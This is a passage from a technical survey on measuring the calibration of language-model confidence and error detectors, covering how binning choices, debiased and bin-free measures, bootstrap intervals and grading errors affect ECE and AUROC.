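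Roelofs and colleagues also tested whether a better estimate of calibration error leads to a better choice of recalibration method. For each of the ten image classifiers, they chose among histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling, once using the usual binned error and once using their own rule. Their discussion of the results describes both as using equal-mass bins, so the comparison concerns the number of bins. They compared each choice with the method that had the lowest error according to curves fitted to the data. The choices matched for 7 of the 10 classifiers with their rule and for 3 with the usual error.

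The new rule and the usual error were both right for three models, so the comparison depends on the four models where they differed. If each were equally likely to win such a case, one of them would win all four about 12% of the time. The fitted curves also favour the new rule, because every curve the researchers considered rises or falls steadily, and the rule assumes nearly the same thing. The result is good evidence that bins can change which recalibration method is chosen, but weaker evidence that this rule is the best remedy.

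The assumption is also less safe for error detectors than for image classifiers. Taparia and colleagues found a score that ranked answers backwards on school mathematics, and Srey and colleagues found one whose accuracy must have risen over part of its range and fallen over another. If detector C's two scores were swapped, accuracy would fall at the first split, and the rule would return to a single bin with an ECE of 0, although the detector would be off by 0.4 on every answer. Before using the rule, researchers should therefore check that AUROC is clearly above 0.5 and look at the reliability diagram for ranges where accuracy falls as the score rises.

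### Bins and stated percentages

Dai and Wang asked recent language models to state their confidence on scales ranging from 0–5 to 0–100, and divided each reply by the scale's maximum. For two of the models, they also computed the ECE with different bins, using 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Scale | 10 equal-width bins | 15 equal-width bins | 20 equal-width bins | 10 equal-mass bins |
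|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 | 0.078 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.075 |

On the usual 0–100 scale, GPT-5.2's ECE ranges from 0.051 to 0.102 depending on the bins, for the same answers and stated percentages. The paper is not fully consistent about these values. Its MMLU summary gives GPT-5.2 an ECE of 0.07 on the 0–100 scale, and its comparison of bin types gives 0.054 instead of 0.051 for ten equal-width bins on the 0–20 scale.

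The rise in calibration error from 10 to 20 bins probably has two causes. First, about 94% of GPT-5.2's stated percentages were multiples of five, so ten bins usually combine two common values, such as 95 and 100, whose errors can cancel, while twenty bins can separate them. Second, extra bins add chance error, though less than the formula for evenly filled bins implies, because three values account for 83% of GPT-5.2's replies on MMLU and many bins are nearly empty.

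The difference between the two bin types is harder to explain. Dai and Wang describe equal-mass bins as each holding about the same number of answers. GPT-5.2's stated confidence was 95 on 41% of the MMLU questions, so ten such bins are possible only if answers with the same confidence go into different bins. The equal-mass results may therefore depend partly on the order of tied answers.

Dai and Wang emphasize that the order of the scales was the same with 10, 15 or 20 bins. Both models had the lowest ECE on the 0–20 scale, followed by 0–50 and then 0–100. But the size of the advantage depends heavily on the bin type. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 lowers the ECE by about 0.03 for each model with ten equal-width bins, but by only 0.003 with ten equal-mass bins, which is far too little to distinguish from chance with 1,000 questions.

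The ECE is therefore weak evidence that the shorter scale improves calibration. Dai and Wang argue for the shorter scale mainly because the models' confidences separated right answers from wrong ones better with it, a comparison that doesn't depend on bins. They recommend looking at the distribution of stated confidences before interpreting a calibration measure, and reporting a measure of ranking next to the ECE.

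### Bins in current use

Researchers have not settled on a standard number of bins. Dai and Wang use 10 equal-width bins by default, which Guo and colleagues' 2017 definition of the ECE permits, and Ghosh and colleagues use 15 bins to audit three confidence signals. Software defaults also differ. Lightning AI's *calibration error* documentation gives 15 bins, while PyHealth's *[core] calibration* documentation gives 20 equal-width bins, with equal-mass bins as an option. On 1,000 answers near a confidence of 0.8, switching from 10 bins to 20 raises a perfectly calibrated detector's expected ECE from 0.032 to 0.045.

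Other evaluations fix the number of answers per bin, for example at 40, 50 or 100, so the chance error doesn't fall as the test grows. For a perfectly calibrated detector with confidences near 0.8, it stays at about 0.050, 0.045 or 0.032 respectively, even with a million answers. Extra answers create more bins, which reduces cancellation within bins but leaves each bin as noisy as before.

Some researchers calculate the number of bins from the size of the test. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, uses equal-mass bins and Sturges' rule, which was devised for histograms. For *n* answers, the number of bins is log₂ *n* + 1, rounded up, with a minimum of five. This gives 9 bins for 200 answers, 11 for 1,000 and 15 for 10,000. The number of bins grows much more slowly than the cube root of *n*, so large tests get fewer bins than they would under a cube-root rule,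 with more cancellation but less chance error.

Sahoo compared three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions: the original, one trained on correct trivia answers, and one rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers suggested by the user. Their ECEs were 0.097, 0.099 and 0.103. The 95% bootstrap intervals were each about 0.05 wide, and a difference at least as large as that between the first and third would arise by chance 38% of the time. Each interval extends further above the measured value than below it, as would happen if resampling adds chance variation that the ECE counts as error.

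The maximum calibration error depends even more on small bins. Sahoo set aside 200 of the 1,000 questions for fitting a recalibration method and measured the original model again on the other 800. The model and its confidences were the same, and Sturges' rule still gives 11 bins. The ECE rose only from 0.097 to 0.101, but the maximum error rose from 0.199 to 0.279.

A paper that reports calibration error should also report the number and type of bins, how it handled ties and bin edges, and the number of answers. Reporting results for several choices of bins is even better, because readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the choice. Measures that correct for chance error or avoid bins also reduce the effect of this choice.

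### The bins behind Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues report RMS calibration errors but don't specify the bins when they describe their method. They took the calculation from *PixMix*, a 2022 paper on image classifiers. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) draw a calibration curve with 10 equal-width bins in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, written for Scale AI, one of the two organizations that created the benchmark. They don't say whether their RMS errors use the same bins.

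Han and colleagues also report each model's mean stated confidence, so readers can check the errors without knowing the bins. The RMS error can't be lower than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, whatever the bins. The table compares this minimum with the reported error, both in percent. Its last two columns are for a test in which the researchers replaced the stated confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100.

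| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Lowest possible RMS error | Reported RMS error | Reported with random confidences | Calculated with random confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34.7 | 34 | 36 | 41 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 58.9 | 57 | 39 | 43 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4 | 96 | 82.6 | 80 | 42 | 47 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 85.0 | 83 | 45 | 51 |

Rounding can explain the result for o3, but the other three errors are lower than any choice of bins could produce if the calculation includes every answer. The errors for random confidences are also too low. Random confidences are unrelated to correctness, so with accuracy *a* the squared calibration error is (0.5 − *a*)² + 1/12, minus a very small correction for the width of the ten bins.

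Both discrepancies would arise if the calculation left out the group of answers with the highest confidence but still divided by the total number of answers. This explanation is inferred from the published numbers: omitting the top 6.5% would bring all four random results to within about one point of the reported values. Whatever the cause, the effect on the stated confidences is only a few points, so the conclusion that o1 and o3-mini were extremely overconfident still holds.

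The choice of bins matters more for o3 than for the older models. o1 stated high confidence on most questions and was usually wrong, so nearly any choice of bins would give a large error in the same direction. o3's confidences were spread almost evenly over the scale, and Han and colleagues saw no strong relation between confidence and accuracy across the ten bins. o3's error was lower than o1's mainly because o3 stated lower confidences, and its error was not significantly lower than the error with random confidences.

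On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, o3 was right 96.7% of the time with a mean stated confidence of 84%. A single bin would give an RMS error of about 13%, but the reported error was 24% because separate bins expose the stated confidences that were far too low. When Han and colleagues also asked the model to explain its confidence, it no longer stated any confidence below 50%, and the error fell to 9%.

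## Calibration measures that correct for bins or do without them

Newer calibration measures are designed to reduce the two errors that bins cause, cancellation and chance variation. Some subtract the chance error and others do without fixed bins, but all still depend on a choice or an assumption.

### Subtracting the chance error

Suppose *n*ₖ answers have the score *s*ₖ, and the true share of right answers at that score is *p*. The observed share *q*ₖ varies around *p* with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*ₖ, so the squared gap is on average (*s*ₖ − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*ₖ. The last term is pure chance. The debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of it from each squared gap:

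debiased squared error = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) · [ (*s*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² − *q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ) / (*n*ₖ − 1) ].

The expected value of the subtracted term is exactly *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*ₖ. If scores vary within a bin, the bin's mean confidence replaces *s*ₖ.

In the ten-answer example, detector A's answers fall into two bins of five. The upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.98 and a share of right answers of 0.8. Its squared gap is 0.0324 and its correction is 0.8 × 0.2/4 = 0.04, which leaves −0.0076. The lower bin has a squared gap of 0.2809 and a correction of 0.06, which leaves 0.2209. The average of the two corrected values is 0.107, and its square root is 0.327.

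| Equal-mass bins | A's RMS error | A's debiased RMS error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.315 |
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.327 |
| 5 | 0.497 | 0.383 |

The debiased error rises less as the bins get smaller. With ten bins the formula fails because it divides by *n*ₖ − 1, so each bin needs at least two answers.

Detector C has no gap at either score, so its debiased squared error is −0.05. A true squared error can't be negative, but the estimates for a perfectly calibrated detector average 0 only if some are negative. Reporting negative results as 0 brings back a small upward bias.

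The estimator comes from meteorology. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, worked out how much data it saves. They assume that a detector uses *B* different scores, none much rarer than average. To estimate the squared error to within half its value, the uncorrected formula needs a number of answers roughly proportional to *B*, while the debiased formula needs a number proportional to √*B*. Chance adds about 1/*n* to the uncorrected estimate for each score, so these additions total about *B*/*n*. After the correction, the remaining errors are as likely to be negative as positive, so they partly cancel.

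For example, with 1,000 answers near a confidence of 0.8 in 15 bins, chance adds 0.0024 to the squared error. The debiased estimator removes this excess, but its estimates still vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 0.0009.

Kumar and colleagues tested both formulas on an image classifier, using 10 or 100 bins. They drew 1,000 random samples of images and compared each estimate with the calibration error on the full set of 7,000. The debiased estimates were closer, especially with many bins or few images.

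### Why binned error is too low with unlimited data

Debiasing does not correct for cancellation within bins. Let *d*(*s*) = *c*(*s*) − *s* be the true gap at confidence *s*. With unlimited answers, a bin's gap is the average of *d* over the bin. The square of this average is smaller than the average of *d*² by the variance of *d* within the bin, so the binned squared error is too low by the average of these variances across bins. The binned absolute error can also be too low, because the absolute value of an average never exceeds the average absolute value. Kumar and colleagues give this proof for any set of bins.

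They also construct, for any choice of bins, a case in which the binned error is 0 but the true error is at least 0.49. When they tested a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 photographs, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

The correction applies to squared gaps. Kumar and colleagues also suggest one for the ordinary ECE, without proven guarantees. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that no estimator of the absolute error can be right on average in every case. Suppose a detector scores every answer 0.5 and the true share of right answers is *θ*. The average result of any estimator based on *n* labels is a polynomial in *θ*, so it is a smooth curve. The true error, |*θ* − 0.5|, has a corner at 0.5, so no polynomial can match it.

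### Kernel smoothing and SmoothECE

Kernel smoothing replaces bins with weights that shrink with distance. To estimate the share of right answers at a score of 0.80, it counts an answer at 0.81 almost fully and one at 0.95 hardly at all. The bandwidth *σ* sets how fast the weights shrink, and choosing it involves the same trade-off as choosing bin width. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2021) uses Silverman's rule, a standard formula for smoothing densities, to set *σ*.

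Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, smooth the differences between label and confidence. At each point *t* on the scale, they compute

*r*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *K*(*s*ᵢ, *t*) · (*y*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ),

where *K* is a bell curve of width *σ* around *s*ᵢ, folded back at 0 and 1 so that no weight leaves the scale. The smoothed error is the area under |*r*(*t*)|. It never rises as *σ* grows, so there is a single bandwidth at which the smoothed error equals *σ* itself. SmoothECE is the value at that bandwidth, and the user has nothing to tune.

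Small changes in the scores can't make the smoothed error jump. If one score moves by a small amount *ε*, its old and new bell curves overlap almost completely. At a fixed bandwidth *σ*, moving every score by at most *ε* changes the smoothed error by at most *ε*(1 + 0.8/*σ*). With bins, the error can jump because an answer that crosses an edge moves its whole weight from one bin to another.

Even the true calibration error can jump when scores change slightly. Detector B gives every answer 0.6 and is perfectly calibrated. Suppose it instead gives right answers 0.599 and wrong ones 0.601. Accuracy is then 100% at 0.599 and 0% at 0.601, so the true error rises from 0 to 0.48. SmoothECE rises only to about 0.02, because Błasiok and Nakkiran designed it to be small whenever a small change in the scores would make the detector calibrated, and here changing each score by 0.001 is enough.

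SmoothECE therefore measures a different quantity from the ECE, so the two values aren't interchangeable. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that the SmoothECE diagram doesn't show how much a recalibration method has blurred the differences between answers, which made histogram binning and isotonic regression hard to compare.

### Cumulative differences

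Sorting the answers by confidence and adding up the differences between label and confidence requires neither bins nor a bandwidth. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) defines the running total after the *k* lowest-scoring answers as

*C*ₖ = (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ), summed over *j* = 1 to *k*, with *C*₀ = 0.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure is the largest distance of the running total from 0. The Kuiper measure is the highest running total minus the lowest, which equals the largest net error over any continuous stretch of the ranking.

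For detector A, the total falls to −0.361 after the six lowest-scoring answers and ends at −0.355, so both measures are 0.361. Ties still need a rule, which is to read the total only after all answers with the same score have been added. This gives detector B the correct value of 0, whereas reading the total after every answer, in the order of the ten-answer table, would give 0.16.

A plot of the running total slopes down where the detector is overconfident and up where it is underconfident, and the steepness of the slope is the size of the gap. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (Tygert, 2021) uses the same kind of plot to compare a group of 5,000 simulated cases with a population of 50,000. The two differed sharply in one narrow range of scores. The cumulative plot showed this difference clearly, while ten bins blurred it and fifty equal-mass bins showed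 it amid a lot of noise.

*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) uses the Kuiper measure because the ECE depends so heavily on the bins. But in cumulative measures, errors in opposite directions still offset each other when they alternate along the scale, so the running total could stay small for a detector that switches many times between over- and underconfidence.

### Isotonic regression as a reliability diagram

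*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) proposed drawing the calibration curve with isotonic regression, which developers also use to recalibrate scores. The algorithm starts with a separate group for each distinct score. Whenever a group has a lower share of right answers than the group below it, it merges the two, until the shares never fall as confidence rises. The data therefore determine the number and edges of the groups.

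The method assumes that the true curve never falls. If that holds, the diagram approaches the true curve as the number of test answers grows. Where the true curve does fall, the diagram has a flat stretch, as *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) points out. Chance also produces flat stretches when there are few answers, so these diagrams often include a consistency band, the range in which the curve would usually lie if the detector were calibrated.

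The table shows these measures for the three detectors and for a case from the discussion of bins, in which 92% of the 50 answers scored 0.82 are right and 78% of the 50 scored 0.88 are right. The true calibration error in that case is 0.10 if the observed shares are the true ones.

| Measure | A | B | C | Answers at 0.82 and 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.355 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
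| SmoothECE | 0.355 | 0 | 0 | 0.047 |
| Kuiper measure, ties added together | 0.361 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Average distance to the isotonic curve | 0.367 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |

All four measures agree on A, B and C. They differ on the last case, where the errors have opposite signs and lie close together. SmoothECE and the Kuiper measure detect about half of the error. Isotonic regression detects less because it merges the two groups and fits a single value of 0.85 to both.

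### Measuring the gain from recalibration

Recalibration can also be used to measure calibration error. If the best possible recalibration lowers a detector's Brier score by 0.03, the detector's squared calibration error was 0.03. The best recalibration function is unknown, but we can fit a function on some of the answers and test it on the others. An imperfect function lowers the score less than the best one would, so the measured reduction is on average no higher than the true error. The ECE usually overestimates calibration error, because it measures the gap on the same answers that it used to estimate the curve.

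Berta and colleagues extend this to the absolute error. For each held-out answer, they take *y* − *s* if the fitted function would raise the confidence and *s* − *y* if it would lower it, then average the results. Only the direction of each adjustment matters, not its size. In the case with answers at 0.82 and 0.88, a function that raises the first group and lowers the second yields the full 0.10, while one that lowers both yields 0.

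The remaining choice is the type of function. The default, V-ECE, combines temperature scaling with a set of small decision trees. It uses five-fold cross-validation, fitting the function on four fifths of the answers, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth has been used for testing.

The estimators were compared on data with a known calibration error, made by fitting a calibration curve to the real results of each of 176 binary classifiers and drawing new labels from that curve. V-ECE estimated the squared calibration error more accurately than the debiased estimator did, and the absolute calibration error more accurately than SmoothECE, which isn't designed to estimate it. But an ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins did about as well as V-ECE, and a version of V-ECE with a simpler recalibration function did slightly better.

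The held-out estimates of absolute error were too high in only 13% to 34% of cases, compared with 69% to 98% for most estimators that reuse the same answers. For squared error, held-out estimates can be much too low. V-ECE's estimate was typically only 37% of the true value, compared with 84% for absolute error. Most of the classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, and none was a language model. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about detectors that are off by 0.2 or 0.3.

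### The calibrated size ratio

A gap of 0.05 is more serious at high confidence. If answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right 90% of the time, there are twice as many errors as the user expects. The same gap at 0.55 raises the errors only from 45% to 50%. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose a measure that takes this into account, the calibrated size ratio:

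CSR = (1/*n*) Σ 1/(1 − *s*ᵢ), summed over the wrong answers.

A perfectly calibrated detector has an expected CSR of 1, and overconfidence raises it. Detectors B and C have a CSR of exactly 1. Detector A's four wrong answers give it a CSR of 6.5, which means a calibrated detector would need about 6.5 times as many answers to produce these errors at these confidences.

The CSR needs no bins, but overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in it. Suppose half the answers have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 85% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.5 and are right 75% of the time. The expected CSR is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, even though the true calibration error is 0.15.

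Martin-Maroto and colleagues turn the ratio into a test by dividing CSR − 1 by its standard deviation under perfect calibration, √(Σ *s*ᵢ/(1 − *s*ᵢ))/*n*. They convert the result into a "risk probability", which is one minus a one-sided p-value. This is not the probability that the detector is overconfident, which would also depend on how common overconfident detectors are.

In their simulations, the test separated overconfident from calibrated scores well. They also applied it to a conventional classifier on 15 datasets. With the original scores, the ratio was more than three standard deviations above 1 on two datasets. It was that high on ten datasets after isotonic regression and on none after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression did badly because it gives a confidence of 1 to any top group that contained only right answers during fitting.

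Stated percentages of 100% cause the same problem. A single wrong answer at 100% makes the ratio infinite, and even a right one makes the standard deviation infinite. Capping such scores just below 1 does make a difference for detector A, although Martin-Maroto and colleagues suggest that it seems to make none. The risk probability is 94% if answer 1 gets 0.999 instead of 1.00, but 71% if it gets 0.9999, even though the answer is right. The ratio suits token probabilities and classifier outputs better than stated percentages.

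### Why the bootstrap exaggerates calibration error

The bootstrap treats the test set as if it were the whole population. The share of right answers in each bin of the test set already differs from the true share by chance, and resampling adds a second round of chance variation. For a perfectly calibrated detector, the squared gaps in the resamples are on average about twice as large as in the test set, and the ECE is about √2 times as large.

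A perfectly calibrated detector has an expected ECE of 0.039 when 1,000 answers with confidence near 0.8 are split into 15 bins. The resamples have an average ECE of about 0.055, and the middle 95% range from roughly 0.037 to 0.074. This interval excludes the true value of 0, and the measured ECE lies near its lower end. Sahoo's intervals for three versions of Qwen3-8B were also shifted upward.

*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) starts from a debiased estimate of the squared calibration error. The main difficulty is that, as the sample size *n* grows, the estimate's chance variation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* for a miscalibrated detector but faster for a calibrated one. The paper's interval allows for both cases, never goes below 0, and includes 0 when the estimate is small enough to have come from a calibrated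 detector.

In simulations with 100 answers, the new method's 90% intervals contained the true error about 90% of the time or more. The bootstrap's intervals contained it much less often when the true error was small. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap gave an interval from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while the new method gave an interval from 0 to 8.3%, which doesn't rule out perfect calibration.

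The method requires a calibration curve without sudden jumps and scores spread over the whole range. Stated percentages don't meet the second condition, but Sun and colleagues also tested the method on them, using four language models and 100 multiple-choice questions on business ethics. The ECEs with 20 bins were 37% for Llama 2 7B, 14% for Llama 3 8B, 9% for Qwen3-8B and 7% for Qwen3-14B. Only Llama 2 7B was significantly miscalibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated detector would have an expected ECE of 14% with confidences near 0.8 and 100 answers divided evenly among 20 bins. The other three models may still be miscalibrated, since a test with only 100 questions could easily miss it.

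### Testing for perfect calibration

A simpler test works with any measure and any bins. A researcher keeps the confidences but randomly relabels each answer, with the confidence as the probability of "right", so that the simulated detector is perfectly calibrated. Repeating this 1,000 times shows which values of the measure a calibrated detector gets by chance. A real value above 95% of the simulated ones is evidence of miscalibration.

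For 200 answers with scores near 0.8, the ECE with 15 bins would have to exceed about 0.115 to indicate miscalibration, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure would have to exceed only about 0.063. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold follows from a formula. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure divided by its standard deviation behaves like the largest distance that a random walk reaches from its start. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is therefore better at detecting slight overconfidence at every score, while bins can be better at detecting errors that alternate between overconfidence and underconfidence.

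Severe overconfidence can be detected without a measure that corrects for bins or one that avoids them. If detector A's confidences were accurate, it would average 0.45 wrong answers out of ten, and it would get four or more wrong in fewer than one test in 1,000.

### What finite data can't establish

These tests can give strong evidence that a detector is miscalibrated, but for continuous scores they can't establish that it is calibrated without an assumption about the calibration curve. Kumar and colleagues point out that such assumptions can't be checked in practice.

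To see why, suppose the scale from 0 to 1 is divided into slices so thin that no two tested answers fall into the same one. One detector is perfectly calibrated. For a second detector, each slice contains only right answers or only wrong ones, chosen at random so that a slice at 0.8 has an 80% chance of containing only right answers. The test data include at most one answer from each slice, and that answer is equally likely to be right for both detectors, so no calculation on the test data can distinguish the two. But near 0.8 the second detector is off by 0.2 in 80% of the slices and by 0.8 in the rest, so its true error there averages 0.32.

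A real detector is unlikely to behave like this, so it is reasonable to assume a smooth or rising curve. Any claim of good calibration still depends partly on that assumption. SmoothECE avoids the problem by measuring something else. It would be close to 0 for both detectors, because tiny changes to the second detector's scores would make that detector calibrated.

Another solution is to limit the number of distinct scores, so that each one has many labels and the calibration error can be measured. Kumar and colleagues fit a smooth recalibration function, divide its outputs into bins, and give every answer the average output of its bin. With 1,000 images for fitting and 100 bins per class, this method left 35% less calibration error than histogram binning.

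### Use in language-model research

Binned ECE is still common in 2025 and 2026 papers on language models, including several discussed above. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents its main results as reductions in ECE and the Brier score.

Some papers have used kernel smoothing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) follows Błasiok and Nakkiran in drawing smoothed reliability diagrams, but with a fixed bandwidth of 0.05, and Yona and colleagues report a smoothed calibration error for their simulated scores. The debiased interval's inventors tried it on language models in the business ethics test. V-ECE and the calibrated size ratio are from 2026, and their inventors tested them on other kinds of classifiers.

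For stated percentages, researchers can improve on the usual ECE with little extra work. They can give each stated value its own bin, subtract the error expected by chance, and compare the result with scores from simulated labels.

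## How wrong labels, pooled data and new data affect both measures

AUROC and ECE both depend on the labels and on which answers are in the test set. Grading mistakes, a test set drawn from several sources, or a change in the questions after testing can shift either measure by more than the usual difference between two detectors.

### Random grading errors

Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict on 10% of answers, chosen at random. Among 1,000 answers to which a calibrated detector assigns a confidence of 0.9, 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. The grader marks 810 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones as correct, so the measured accuracy is 0.82 and the detector looks overconfident by 0.08.

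More generally, if the grader marks a share *f* of the wrong answers as right and a share *m* of the right answers as wrong, then

observed share right = *f* + (1 − *f* − *m*) · true share right.

With *f* and *m* both at 0.1, every measured share of right answers moves toward 0.5. Detector C's scores of 0.8 and 0.4 are calibrated, but the answers with those scores would appear to be right 74% and 42% of the time, which gives an ECE of 0.04 on a large test. An underconfident detector that gives 0.82 to answers that are right 90% of the time would look perfectly calibrated.

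*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) points out that a larger test doesn't remove the bias from wrong labels. A majority vote of several graders may not remove it either. If three graders each make independent errors on 10% of answers, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of them, so where the true share is 0.9, the observed share is still only 0.878. Voting helps less if the graders tend to make the same mistakes. Recalibrating on labels that are wrong 10% of the time does harm, because it lowers a correct score of 0.9 to 0.82.

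Hanada and Futami replace each label *y* with (*y* − *f*)/(1 − *f* − *m*) and compute the ECE as usual. With 10% errors, a "right" label becomes 1.125 and a "wrong" label becomes −0.125, so an observed share of 0.82 labeled "right" becomes an average of exactly 0.90. At this error rate, the correction also increases random variation in each bin by a quarter. The error rates can be estimated by comparing the labels with trusted ones. Without trusted labels, they can be estimated from the pattern of agreement among three or more graders, provided the graders err independently. Two judge models that accept the same plausible mistakes would violate that condition.

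For AUROC, the relevant shares are different. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers among those labelled right, and *b* the share of right answers among those labelled wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the scores, a random pair with one answer of each label falls into one of four cases:

| Answer labelled right is really | Answer labelled wrong is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
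|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | true AUROC |
| right | right | (1 − *a*)*b* | ½ |
| wrong | wrong | *a*(1 − *b*) | ½ |
| wrong | right | *ab* | 1 − true AUROC |

Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and subtracting 0.5 gives

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − *a* − *b*)(true AUROC − 0.5).

At a base rate of 0.6 with 10% of labels wrong, 58% of the answers are labeled "right". Of those 58 percentage points, 4 are mislabeled, so *a* is 0.069. The other 42% includes 6 mislabeled points, so *b* is 0.143. The factor is 0.788, which reduces a true AUROC of 0.85 to 0.776 and a perfect detector's AUROC from 1 to 0.894.

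Wrong labels also make AUROC depend on the base rate. If 90% of the answers are right, half of the answers that the same grader labels as wrong are actually right. The true AUROC of 0.85 is then measured as 0.67.

According to the formula, wrong labels shrink every detector's AUROC toward 0.5 by the same factor, so on a large test the detectors keep their order as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with showing in 2015 that the scores with the best AUROC on corrupted labels also have the best AUROC on clean ones. But the differences between detectors shrink too, so detecting a given true difference takes more answers, roughly 60% more at a factor of 0.788.

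### Errors that depend on the length of the answer

All this assumes that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores. If they are related, the measured AUROC can be too low or too high. Detector A gave answer 10 its lowest score. If the grader wrongly marks that answer as right, A's AUROC falls from 0.875 to 0.714. If the grader instead makes the same mistake on answer 5, which A scored 0.96, the AUROC rises to 0.952. Because all of A's scores are in one bin, either mistake lowers the ECE from the correct 0.355 to 0.255.

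Differences in answer length can cause many wrong labels. ROUGE-L, a common automatic grader, finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. Its usual form combines the shares of the reference and of the answer that this sequence covers. Suppose the reference is "Canberra". The answer "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 2/7, or 0.286, because five of its six words aren't in the reference. With a common cut-off of 0.3, the full sentence is labelled wrong. A detector that multiplies token probabilities also tends to give longer answers less confidence, so the evaluation counts its low confidence in this correct answer as a successful detection.

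Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight detectors with seven graders, on answers from four models to four sets of questions. Changing only the grader changed the order of the detectors. Using the length of the answer as the score was competitive with real detectors when the graders were based on word overlap or similarity of meaning, but it came last when the graders were language models.

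To find out which graders to trust, the researchers had four people check each of 450 answers. Model judges agreed best with them. Agreement for word-overlap graders depended heavily on the cut-off, and the best cut-off differed between question sets. Santilli and colleagues describe AUROC as "noisy but *unbiased*" when grading errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, but their derivation, which uses the same four cases as the table, shows a bias toward 0.5. Such errors don't change the order of the detectors, although length bias can.

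*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures the effect on published detection methods. It uses the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three sets of questions, and labels them once with ROUGE-L and once with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the resulting AUROCs are:

| Model and questions | Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Model judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, search queries | Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
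| Mistral, search queries | Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Mistral, search queries | Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Llama, trivia | Perplexity | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Llama, trivia | Semantic entropy | 0.769 | 0.832 |

Effective rank, which measures how many independent directions a model's hidden states span, was the best detector on Mistral's search queries with ROUGE-L labels. Semantic entropy was best with the judge's labels. Across Mistral's results, the AUROCs from the two sets of labels had a correlation of only 0.55.

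The paper's headline figure is a drop of up to 45.9%, for perplexity in the first row. That percentage divides the difference by the lower value. Dividing by the higher value, as is usual for a drop, gives 31.5%. Neither percentage accounts for the chance level of 0.5, and perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over chance. With the judge's labels, all six detectors had a lower average AUROC on Mistral's answers, but three of the six had a higher one on Llama's.

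Random mistakes by ROUGE-L can't explain the drops, since they would have made the AUROCs measured with its labels too low. Random mistakes by the judge could explain them, but the results when three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's answers suggest otherwise. The judge's agreement score with the annotators was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE-L. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on a random sample.

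Length still outperformed some detectors when the judge's labels were used. The average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral's answers, below semantic entropy at 0.732 but above the four other detectors in that comparison. On Llama's answers it reached 0.721, below four of the five. Length came last in Santilli and colleagues' results, which is consistent with this because a detector can come last and still do better than chance. Wrong answers do tend to be longer in these data, so length is partly a real signal and partly an artefact of grading. A simple test is to report the AUROC of length next to that of any new detector.

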